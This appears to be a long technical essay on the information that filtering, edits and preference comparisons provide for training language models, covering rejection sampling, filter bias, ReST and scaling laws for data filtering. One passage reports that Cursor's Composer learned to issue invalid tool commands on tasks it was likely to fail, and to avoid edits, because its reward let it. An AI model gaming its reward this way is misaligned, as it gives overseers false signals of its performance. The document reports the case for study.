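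A user in a hurry may fix only the worst sentence. Fine-tuning on the edited text then trains the model to imitate writing that is only partly improved, but the comparison between the original and edited versions is still valid. In tests with simulated users in two domains, combining the methods worked better than using any one alone. Users don't need payment because they edit to get a result they want.

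For *HelpSteer3* (2025), hired annotators were supposed to revise model answers according to written feedback, but some made the changes they personally thought were needed instead. A model trained on the good edits often returned the original answer unchanged. *HelpSteer3* therefore pairs good edits with edits that departed from the feedback and with unchanged answers, so that a model can learn from the comparison.

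Human selection of generated answers is still worthwhile because people can usually recognise a good answer with much less effort than it takes to write one. How much it helps depends on both the model that generates the answers and the person who judges them.

### Testing the rejection-sampling account

If filtering works like rejection sampling, several things should follow:

- A weak generator should be inefficient even with an excellent filter, because it rarely produces anything worth keeping.
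- With the same generator, a more accurate filter should lead to a better trained model.
- Filtering should matter less as the generator's ordinary output approaches what one wants.
- Giving extra weight to good outputs that the generator produces too rarely should work better than treating all good outputs alike.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, provided an early test of the role of filter quality. Their theory concerns a generator that labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and is wrong with probability p. The filter keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels are in the majority after filtering if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

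p < p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data and under idealised conditions, a model trained on the kept labels is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate, p, is below a threshold, p*, and perfectly wrong if p is above it. The threshold is 0.5 without a filter and 1 with a flawless filter. If a filter passes all the correct labels and a quarter of the wrong ones, p* is 0.8, so the trained model can be perfectly accurate even when the generator is wrong almost 80% of the time.

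They then trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of the matrices. When the researchers had it keep 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of them, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. The model often produced a good answer, but its probabilities did not reliably identify it. A judge can supply the missing information by picking one of the 50 candidates, which takes at most 5.6 bits.

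In the training experiment, the generator gave one answer to each of up to 10 million new matrices, and a new model learned from these answers. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as many examples as the generator had seen. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also deliberately weakened the checker by letting some wrong answers through at random. With the largest dataset, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65.

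That p* corresponds to a checker that keeps every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Since the generator was right only a fifth of the time, roughly two thirds of the kept answers would still have been wrong. For a generator with an 80% error rate, the theory puts this turning point at 0.8, though Feng and colleagues see their result as a match. The mismatch isn't surprising, because eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, whereas in a two-class problem all the errors agree with each other. It suggests that a filter can be quite inaccurate and still help, as long as it favours correct answers and the mistakes it lets through aren't all alike.

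Their other experiment used news summaries, with models now several generations old. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. One filter kept the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on these did better than a model trained on every professional summary in the collection. The human information entered through the comparison with the professional summaries, which decided what to keep even though none of their text entered this training set. (The test score also measured shared words, so the filter selected for exactly what the test rewarded.)

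Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it selected the Llama-2 summaries that it found most predictable, the result was about as good as random selection. This is consistent with the prediction about filter accuracy, because p* was also low for Llama-3 in this role. A developer therefore can't infer how well a model or a person will judge from how well they write.

### Why a model sometimes gains by selecting its own outputs

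In the summary experiment, Llama-2 also improved when trained on those of its own summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. This process took in outside information, because it selected among articles as well as summaries, and most of the articles were new to the model. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to these new articles and the resulting change in the mix of articles, and add that self-selection tends to favour examples that are easy to learn. In the matrix task, where the model could select only among its answers to the same matrix, selecting the most probable ones didn't help.

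*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has a model answer unlabelled questions, check its own solutions and train on those that pass. This adds new questions and computation, but no outside judgement of the answers.

Selecting examples across prompts can also cause harm, because few of the kept examples may come from hard prompts. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with a generator of handwritten digits. They had to keep the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because easily drawn digits would otherwise have dominated the selection.

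### Better filters and better generators

Yi and colleagues also tested how the quality of the filter affects training. Their generator had seen only 500 real images, while the filter, a network that estimated whether an image was real, had trained on up to 60,000. The more real images the filter had seen, the more the generator improved. With weak filters, the generator soon stopped improving or got worse. They use a simpler statistical model to show why filtering can help or harm. Discarding implausible samples reduces random error, but it also pulls the result towards what the filter treats as plausible. One round of training therefore helps only if the reduction in random error outweighs the filter's bias.

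Larger projects, all of which used programs or models as judges, provide evidence that filtering matters less with a good generator. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) collected worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and tried many ways of removing bad ones. Training on a random half of the mathematics solutions led to an average score of 64.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 61.4 for the same number of solutions approved by a GPT model and 65.6 for all the solutions. No filter for mathematics, code or science gave a clear advantage over keeping everything, and the project dropped answer filtering.

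*Harness-Zero* (2026) reports 43% on a spreadsheet test after training on all 691 recorded attempts, and 44% after training on the filtered ones. On another set of tasks, keeping the failures gave better results than keeping only the successes. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which trains models to work at a computer's command line, filtering changed the score from 56.0 to 56.4 on easier data and from 53.2 to 55.4 on harder data, where it removed half the examples. (The scores have margins of two to three points, so the difference on harder data could be chance.)

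These results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. A failed attempt by a strong model often contains many correct steps, which a filter that checks only the final result discards. An inaccurate filter would also appear useless, however good the generator was. Separating these explanations would require varying the generator and the filter independently, as Feng and colleagues did in their simulations.

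There is less evidence on reweighting. The closest test is by Huang and colleagues, who used a form of rejection sampling that limits how much more probable any answer can become. On school mathematics problems, the method's accuracy didn't fall as the number of samples grew, whereas picking the highest-scoring answer raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. But this tests protection against a faulty scorer more than the value of restoring rare good answers.

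### Training on what users accept

The code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model on its users' choices. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next change to the code and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. In 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Users judge the suggestions as a by-product of their work, and they know what they intend to do next, which the code doesn't always reveal.

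An older approach puts a filter between the model and the user. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, calculated a score from 11 features of the situation, such as whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor trained the model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

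0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to write better code.

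By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit remains in the code is a better sign of quality than whether someone pressed a key, but it takes longer to observe.

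The rules for turning users' behaviour into training data also caused problems. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Failures with an invalid command therefore went unpenalised, and Composer began to issue such commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

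## Stricter filters and smaller datasets

A stricter filter keeps fewer examples, but each one reflects more selection. If the filter keeps a fraction α of the examples, each kept example reflects log₂(1/α) bits of selection. The strictest practical filter is the best choice in some circumstances and a bad one in others.

### Ten thousand judged outputs

Suppose people judge 10,000 outputs. If they keep half, they get 5,000 examples with 1 bit of selection each. If they keep 10%, they get 1,000 examples with 3.32 bits each, and if they keep 1%, they get 100 examples with 6.64 bits each. The total falls from 5,000 bits to about 3,320 and then to about 660.

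The total per judged output is α·log₂(1/α). Its slope is

−log₂ α − 1/ln 2

which is zero when ln α = −1, so the maximum lies at α = 1/e, or about 37%. The top of the curve is quite flat. Keeping a quarter of the outputs gives the same total as keeping half.

Rejections carry information too, log₂(1/(1−α)) bits each. Adding them gives the entropy of the verdicts, which peaks at α = 50%.

| Acceptance rate | Outputs kept | Bits per kept output | Bits from kept outputs | Bits from all 10,000 verdicts |
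|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 36.8% (1/e) | 3,679 | 1.44 | 5,307 | 9,490 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.32 | 3,320 | 4,690 |
| 1% | 100 | 6.64 | 660 | 810 |

Using the rejected outputs as well as the accepted ones doubles the total information when the filter accepts 50% of outputs, but adds only about a fifth when it accepts 1%. Fine-tuning on the accepted outputs leaves out the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with negative scores can use them, and so can training a model to tell accepted outputs from rejected ones.

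All these figures count bits of selection, not usefulness, so the rule about an even number of letters would score as well as any other filter. Conversely, Mao and colleagues point out that a single bit can choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The totals also assume that no verdict can be predicted from the others. If the judge's only rule is "at most two sentences", a few dozen verdicts reveal it, and the remaining thousands add almost nothing. The model also may not be able to use all of the information. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) measures this gap as a number of verifications.

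Average quality rises as the filter gets stricter. If quality follows a bell curve and the judge ranks perfectly, the kept outputs average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean at an acceptance rate of 50%, 1.75 at 10% and 2.67 at 1%. The 100 examples kept at 1% therefore have the highest average quality and the fewest bits in total. But an average estimated from 100 examples has about seven times the random error of one estimated from 5,000, and a model fine-tuned on so few may learn their accidental features.

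### What is in short supply

An acceptance rate of 1/e is optimal when the number of judged outputs is fixed and only the kept ones enter training. If the number of kept examples is fixed instead, a stricter filter always gives more bits. With 1,000 kept examples, the filter gives 1,000 bits at an acceptance rate of 50%, 3,320 at 10% and 6,640 at 1%, but the judge has to go through 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 outputs respectively.

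That may be affordable if a program judges the outputs, but the developer still has to pay to generate them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that generating text is much more expensive than reading it, because moving data in and out of memory limits the speed, and that a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At an acceptance rate of 1%, a developer pays for an average of 100 attempts per accepted example.

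With a fixed number of human hours, the answer depends on how long each verdict takes. If all verdicts take equally long, 1/e is still best. Usually a reviewer can reject an answer at the first serious error but has to read a good one to the end, and perhaps check its facts. Say that each output takes one minute, and each kept output another k minutes. The bits per minute are then

α·log₂(1/α) / (1 + kα)

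and the maximum satisfies ln α = −1 − kα. For k = 10 this gives an acceptance rate of about 12% and 0.167 bits per minute, twice as many as at 50% and almost three times as many as at 1%. Expensive acceptances therefore favour a stricter filter. A strict standard that makes reviewers agonise over borderline cases has the opposite effect.

Reviewers also provide more information per hour if a program removes the obvious failures first. When 1% of outputs are good, a perfect judge's verdict has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If the program raises the share of good outputs to 30%, each verdict has 0.88 bits, so an hour of review yields eleven times as much information.

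### When the judge makes mistakes

Real judges pass some bad outputs and reject some good ones. Suppose 1% of outputs are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only 90 of the 585 outputs kept, about 15%, are good.

With H(q) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability q, the mutual information between a verdict and an output's quality is

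H(0.0585) − [0.01·H(0.9) + 0.99·H(0.05)] ≈ 0.321 − 0.288 = 0.033 bits

A perfect judge would provide 0.081 bits. This judge, who is right about 95% of the time, provides about two fifths of that, and the resulting training set is mostly bad.

If a better generator produced good outputs half the time, 95% of the outputs the same judge kept would be good. When only 1% are good, bad outputs outnumber good ones by 99 to 1, so a judge with even a small error rate keeps more bad outputs than there are good ones. Tightening the standard for a weak generator can therefore help less than expected.

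If a second, equally accurate judge reviews the 585 kept outputs, 81 good and about 25 bad ones remain. This raises the share of good outputs to 77% and adds 6% to the reviewing work. It works only if the two judges make independent mistakes, because a second judge who believes the same fluent falsehoods as the first adds little.

Automatic checks have a similar weakness. A checker that reads only the final answer to a mathematical problem does not verify the steps before it, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) emphasises, so a lucky guess passes. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of cooperating models, addresses lucky guesses by judging strategies before individual attempts. It first finds sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good scores over many attempts, and then keeps the best attempt that follows such a sequence. Averaging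 over attempts reduces the influence of luck but requires more attempts per example.

### When the judge's own estimate is off

A judge can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Yi and colleagues quantify the trade-off between random error and bias in this case. Their main results concern linear regression, but the mechanism is easier to see in their simpler example of estimating a single mean.

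An average of n₀ real measurements, each with variance σ², has an expected squared error of σ²/n₀. Now treat this average as a generator. It produces artificial measurements scattered around itself, a judge discards those outside some interval, and the average of the n₁ that remain becomes the new estimate. The new squared error, in units of σ², is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀

m₁ is how far the interval pulls the average away from the truth, m₂ is the fraction of the variance left inside the interval, and m₃ measures how lopsided the remaining values are. The term m₂/n₁ comes from the limited number of artificial measurements and shrinks as developers generate more. Generating more does not reduce m₁², which comes from the judge's bias. The last term contains what is left of the original error. If the judge is unbiased, m₁ is zero and the last term is m₂²/n₀, which is less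 than the original 1/n₀ because m₂ is below 1.

A stricter filter reduces error more when the judge is accurate, but a smaller mistake by the judge is enough to make it harmful. With 100 real measurements and a practically unlimited supply of artificial ones, an interval that extends one standard deviation to either side of the truth gives m₂ = 0.29, and one round of training reduces the squared error by about 92%. An interval twice as wide reduces it by 40%. But the narrow filter does harm once its centre is more than about 0.13 standard deviations from the truth, while the limit for the wide one is about 0.28. With 10,000 real measurements, both limits are ten times smaller, because the generator is already good and the judge has to be even more accurate to improve it.

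In the regression model, the judge has an estimate θ_c of the coefficients and a radius r around it within which the true coefficients θ* lie. The judge accepts a data point (x, y) if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The learner receives only the yes or no. The judge's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*, and a smaller r makes the filter stricter. The error after one round has the same form as before, summed over the directions in the data.

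Repeating the process leads somewhere else. In each round the current model generates new data, the judge filters it, and a new model trains on what is left. After k rounds,

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ·E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + (a term for random error)

with ρ below 1. If the number of kept examples grows without limit, the random error vanishes and the model converges to the judge's estimate θ_c, whether or not θ_c is right. Strictness affects only the speed. In the example with the mean, the narrow filter leaves about 29% of the remaining distance after each round and the wide one 77%, so getting within 1% of the starting distance takes about 4 rounds or 18. Even a perfect judge needs several rounds, however many examples each one contains. A slightly biased judge can improve the model at first and then make it worse, and a strongly biased one can ruin it.

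Yi and colleagues also prove that, for a single mean, the estimate never settles under a one-sided filter. If the judge rejects only values that are too high, the estimate eventually falls below any given number. A reviewer who objects to long answers but never to short ones would similarly push a language model toward shorter answers, although a real model has other constraints.

The simulations agree closely with these results. With 100 real and 800 artificial data points, one round of training helped when the judge's bias was small and hurt when it was large. Over 60 rounds, as the number of examples rose from 100 to 5,500, the model moved to the biased judge's estimate, and it moved faster when the filter was stricter.

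The theory is less exact for MNIST's handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with the best filter, the generator that started from 500 real images scored 21.17 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. On another measure, based on how well the model predicts unseen real digits, the filtered generators improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is again better). The digits kept looking sharper because the filter selected for realism, but it had no way to preserve variety. Adding 50,000 images per round instead of 5,000 sped up the early gains but led to nearly the same final score. When the generator started from all 60,000 real images, filtering prevented deterioration but brought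 no improvement, which fits the smaller tolerance for bias when there is more real data.

Yi and colleagues also adapted the news-summary experiment of Feng and colleagues, running it for 15 rounds on the XSUM dataset with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. The filter again kept the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. The model's score on new articles rose and then levelled off, while without a filter it stayed near its starting value. However, the model wrote only its single most likely summary for each article, so the filter chose among articles rather than among summaries of the same article. The filter therefore favoured articles the model already summarised well.

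### Hard examples or easy ones

Using a small dataset raises the question of which examples it should contain. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) try to explain why fine-tuning on a thousand carefully chosen solutions sometimes works better than on a hundred thousand.

In the model, a generator assigns points in a high-dimensional space to one of two classes. The generator, the judge and the truth each correspond to a direction in that space. The generator mislabels a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the points, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. For ρ = 0.9, this is about 14%. The judge rates points near the dividing line as hard and distant ones as easy. It may select points by difficulty alone, or may also require that their labels look correct.

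When data is abundant and an excellent judge selects examples by difficulty, it is best to keep the hard examples if the generator is nearly perfect and the easy ones if it is poor. This makes sense because a slightly misplaced dividing line produces wrong labels mostly among the points near it, so a weak generator's hard examples are the most likely to be wrong.

Dohmatob and colleagues then compared four situations, combining plentiful or scarce data with a strong or poor generator. Keeping all the data gave the lowest error in three of them. Keeping only a small set of hard examples did better only when data were plentiful and the generator was strong. A small curated set is therefore a good choice when data are plentiful and the model has little left to learn from easy examples.

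In published results on AIME, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 16.5% before fine-tuning and 56.7% after training on 1,000 curated solutions. It scored 53.3% when trained on the full set of 59,000 from which those solutions were selected, and 50.2% when trained on a separate set of 114,000. More data did help on the hardest questions, where the score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the difference to the model being a strong generator for most of the questions and a weak one for the hardest.

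I would be wary of that explanation if it were the only evidence.

These projects match the theory only loosely, because a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions and the Qwen model only learned from them. The datasets also differ in more than size. On the hardest questions, the model trained on the set of 114,000 examples scored 47.9%, lower than the model trained on the set of 10,000.

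An experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matches the theory more closely. One image classifier both labelled the photographs and chose which to keep. Keeping the easy ones worked better when the classifier had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels.

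### Losing hard prompts and rare answers

A filter for correctness tends to favor easy examples, even if no one intends it to. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and that 19% of the answers are good for 500 easy prompts and 1% for 500 hard ones. A perfect judge would accept 10% of the answers overall, about 950 to easy prompts and 50 to hard ones, so the hard prompts' share of the data would drop from half to 5%. About 450 of the 500 hard prompts would have no accepted answers and drop out of the data.

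Keeping the best answer to every prompt would preserve the balance between easy and hard prompts, but for most of the hard prompts the best of ten answers is still wrong. Developers can instead keep sampling until each prompt has a good answer. That takes 100 judgements on average for a hard prompt and about 5 for an easy one, so most of the human work would go to the hard prompts. Yi and colleagues' regression theory avoids the problem by assuming that the same number of examples pass the filter in every direction.

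Small datasets also lose variety by chance. If 1% of acceptable answers use a particular approach, a set of 100 kept answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, while a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one. *F-GRPO* (2026) addresses the same problem in the small batches used in reinforcement learning.

A model can lose more variety than the filter removes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. Perfect filtering of the starting model's output would leave about 2.9 bits of entropy, equivalent to about seven equally likely sequences. But the policy chose the third symbol based only on the second, so it could not reproduce the filtered distribution. Training reduced its entropy from about 4.5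 bits to 0.06, so it produced the same sequence almost every time. Even with this limitation, it could have kept more variety, for example by alternating between 000, 111 and 222.

A drop in the variety of a model's outputs isn't always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* distinguishes variety among failed answers, which training should reduce, from variety among valid ways of reaching a correct answer. A single entropy figure for a model's outputs combines both kinds.

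### Raising the threshold in stages

Developers can start with a lenient filter and tighten it during training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, using rejection sampling with a threshold on the reward model's score. ReST fine-tunes the model on the outputs above the threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the smaller, higher-scoring set that remains from the same batch. The thresholds came from the series 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because language models quickly overfit small datasets, each stage started from the previous stage's model and used a lower learning rate.

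They tested this on machine translation, using a reward model that predicts translation quality. On German-to-English translation, the average reward was 70.9 out of 100 for the starting model and 71.9 after training on its unfiltered outputs. Four stages of filtering raised it to 77.8, and a second batch, generated by the improved model, raised it to 83.1. Generating translations is the expensive part, so using each batch several times saves money.

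Human raters preferred the translations from every version of ReST to those of the starting model. However, they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They rated the version that used a single batch highest, even though a second batch raised the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it had trained on. A threshold of 0.99 is very strict, but it selects translations by the reward model's scores, which can differ from human ratings.

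*Beyond Human Data* (2023) later simplified the method for mathematics and code. Because answers there are either right or wrong, there is no threshold to raise, and each batch gets one stage of training. *ReST-RL* (2025) filters partial solutions instead of complete ones. The selected beginnings serve as starting points for further training rather than as examples to imitate. The model writes new endings from them and learns from the endings' scores by reinforcement learning.

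Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, asked how many filtered examples each round should use if the total budget is fixed. They solve a simple case in which the generator produces numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², and the filter accepts a number x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²). A smaller κ means a stricter filter. The best number of kept examples in round t is proportional to

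(1 + σ²/κ²)ᵗ

If σ equals κ, the number of kept examples should double each round. A budget of 3,100 kept examples over five rounds would be split into 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Later rounds shrink the random errors of earlier ones, but nothing corrects the errors of the last round, so it should have the most examples. The formula also implies that the number should grow faster when the filter is stricter. ReST shrinks the dataset within a batch, which is consistent with this because Yang and colleagues consider a new batch in every round.

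Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only those with the correct final answer. On problems of medium difficulty, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.3% when the number of examples doubled each round, compared with at most 41.7% when the number stayed constant and 40.8% when it increased steadily. On the easiest and hardest problems, doubling had an advantage of under 2 percentage points. The researchers chose which doubling schedule to report after trying several growth rates, so its advantage may be somewhat overstated.

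### Filtering and the computing budget

How strict a filter should be also depends on the computing power available for training. Most of the evidence comes from using programs to filter web pages, but the trade-off is similar when people judge a model's outputs.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) trained models that match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% whose captions fitted best. When training processed 128 million pairs, counting repetitions, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million pairs, training on the whole pool worked better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, and it learns less from an example each time it is repeated. The researchers model this by, in effect, halving an example's usefulness after a certain number of repetitions,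 so a large set of mediocre examples can eventually become more useful than a small, excellent set.

Repetition isn't the only reason. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web text by its similarity to test questions and trained language models without repeating any of it. The best share to keep still rose with computing power, from about 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. The researchers describe the trend by

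best share (in %) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations, so ten times the computing power calls for a filter about 1.8 times as permissive. When they trained a model of fixed size for longer, the best share rose much more slowly. Model size thus seems to matter a good deal, perhaps because larger models can extract more from noisy text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and conclude that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. For the smallest models, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions continued to give better results than the full sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample eventually gave better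 results. Larger models even benefited from added documents with their words in random order, which still show which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, ten million times the largest budget in the previous study's trend. For German, which has less text available, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) favours filtering strictly and training repeatedly on what remains.

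These results don't carry over directly to people judging a model's answers. Scrambled text is easy to recognise, so a large model can learn to treat it as a separate kind of document. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, but say they found little of it in Common Crawl. Such text is common among a language model's rejected answers. A fluent answer with a wrong date otherwise resembles a correct one, and training on both gives the model no way to learn which date is right.

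## How much information a preference comparison carries

If two answers differ only in a date, a judge's choice between them can show which date is right. The choice has only two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. In practice it carries less, because judges make mistakes and some choices are easy to predict.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual model of such verdicts dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it for paired comparisons of any kind. Every answer has a score s, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

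P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If A beats B with odds of 2.7 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, then A should beat C with odds of 7.4 to 1.

The model scores all answers to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats a judge's inconsistency as chance, which has less effect as the gap between two answers' scores grows. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so comparisons show only how answers score relative to each other.

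### Noisy labels

If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the judge's label is wrong with probability q, the label carries 1 − H(q) bits about the true order, as with the coin witness. A label that matches the true order 73% of the time carries only 0.16 bits.

Researchers can rarely observe how often labels match the true order. They usually measure how often two annotators agree, which is a different quantity. Two equally careful annotators who make independent mistakes agree when both are right or both are wrong:

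agreement = (1 − q)² + q²

An agreement rate of 73% therefore means that each annotator errs about 16% of the time, and each label carries about 0.36 bits. Treating the agreement rate as the annotator's accuracy would underestimate the information by more than half.

Agreement varies a lot between tasks. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, reports about 80% agreement in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of generated images and agreed 83.8% of the time. That figure excludes pairs that either annotator called a tie, so it probably leaves out the hardest ones.

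Two people can disagree because their tastes differ or because they were careless. Asking the same person twice removes the differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same answer 68% of the time. With only 75 pairs, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

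| Judgements | Agreement | Implied error rate | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions, same person after three days | 68% | 20% | 0.28 |
| The example above | 73% | 16% | 0.36 |
| Legal answers, two people | about 80% | 11% | 0.49 |
| Images, two people, ties left out | 84% | 9% | 0.57 |

The last two columns assume that all pairs are equally hard. But an agreement rate of 73% could also arise if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 54%. Labels would then carry 1 bit on the clear pairs and nothing on the rest, or 0.46 bits on average. A developer who could identify the unclear pairs in advance could leave them unlabelled, which would save more than half the cost and lose no information. The formula also overstates the information if annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, because they then agree even when they are wrong.

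Developers can reduce noise by collecting several labels for each pair, but this uses up labels quickly. With an error rate of 16%, three labels on the same pair carry a total of 0.71 bits, while one label on each of three pairs gives a total of 1.1 bits.

Extra labels do help developers find pairs that people dispute. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators label each pair, kept the three labels that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. The remaining labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that the final dataset is consistent, but it is weaker evidence of how well the annotators agreed, because keeping the three closest labels out of five would raise agreement even if everyone answered at random.

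### What the noise reveals

Noise makes one label less informative about which of two answers is better, but it makes it possible to estimate from many labels how far apart the answers are. A judge who never made mistakes would choose the better answer every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better. If noisy judges choose A over B a fraction p of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the gap in quality as ln[p/(1 − p)].

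How much better one outcome is than another matters when an action has an uncertain result. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of choosing between a safe option that pays 0 and a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. An error-free judge who compares the outcomes ranks winning above the safe option, and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. These rankings therefore don't show whether the gamble is a good choice, which it is only if the prize is more than 10. A language model faces a similar choice when it can either guess or admit that it doesn't know.

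Learning the size of a preference from the noise in judges' choices takes many labels. For example, if each unit of prize adds 0.1 to the score, judges prefer the win to the safe option 71% of the time when the prize is 9 and 75% of the time when it is 11. Telling these rates apart reliably takes well over a thousand labels.

### Rankings

A judge who ranks n answers picks one of n! possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂(n!) bits. For nine answers, the maximum is about 18.5 bits, although the ranking produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

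| Answers ranked | Pairs | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Treating the 36 pairs as 36 separate bits would overstate the information by almost a factor of two. Ranking still uses a judge's reading time much better than comparing separate pairs, because the judge can read each answer once and compare it with all the others. But putting nine answers in order can take 19 or more comparisons, and answers next to each other in the ranking are often close in quality, so their order is the least reliable part.

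Many projects ask people only to pick the best of four answers, which gives at most 2 bits. Researchers often convert such a choice into three pairs, in which the winner beats each of the others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, analyses four-way choices after expanding them into pairs. The three pairs together still contain at most 2 bits.

### Whole datasets

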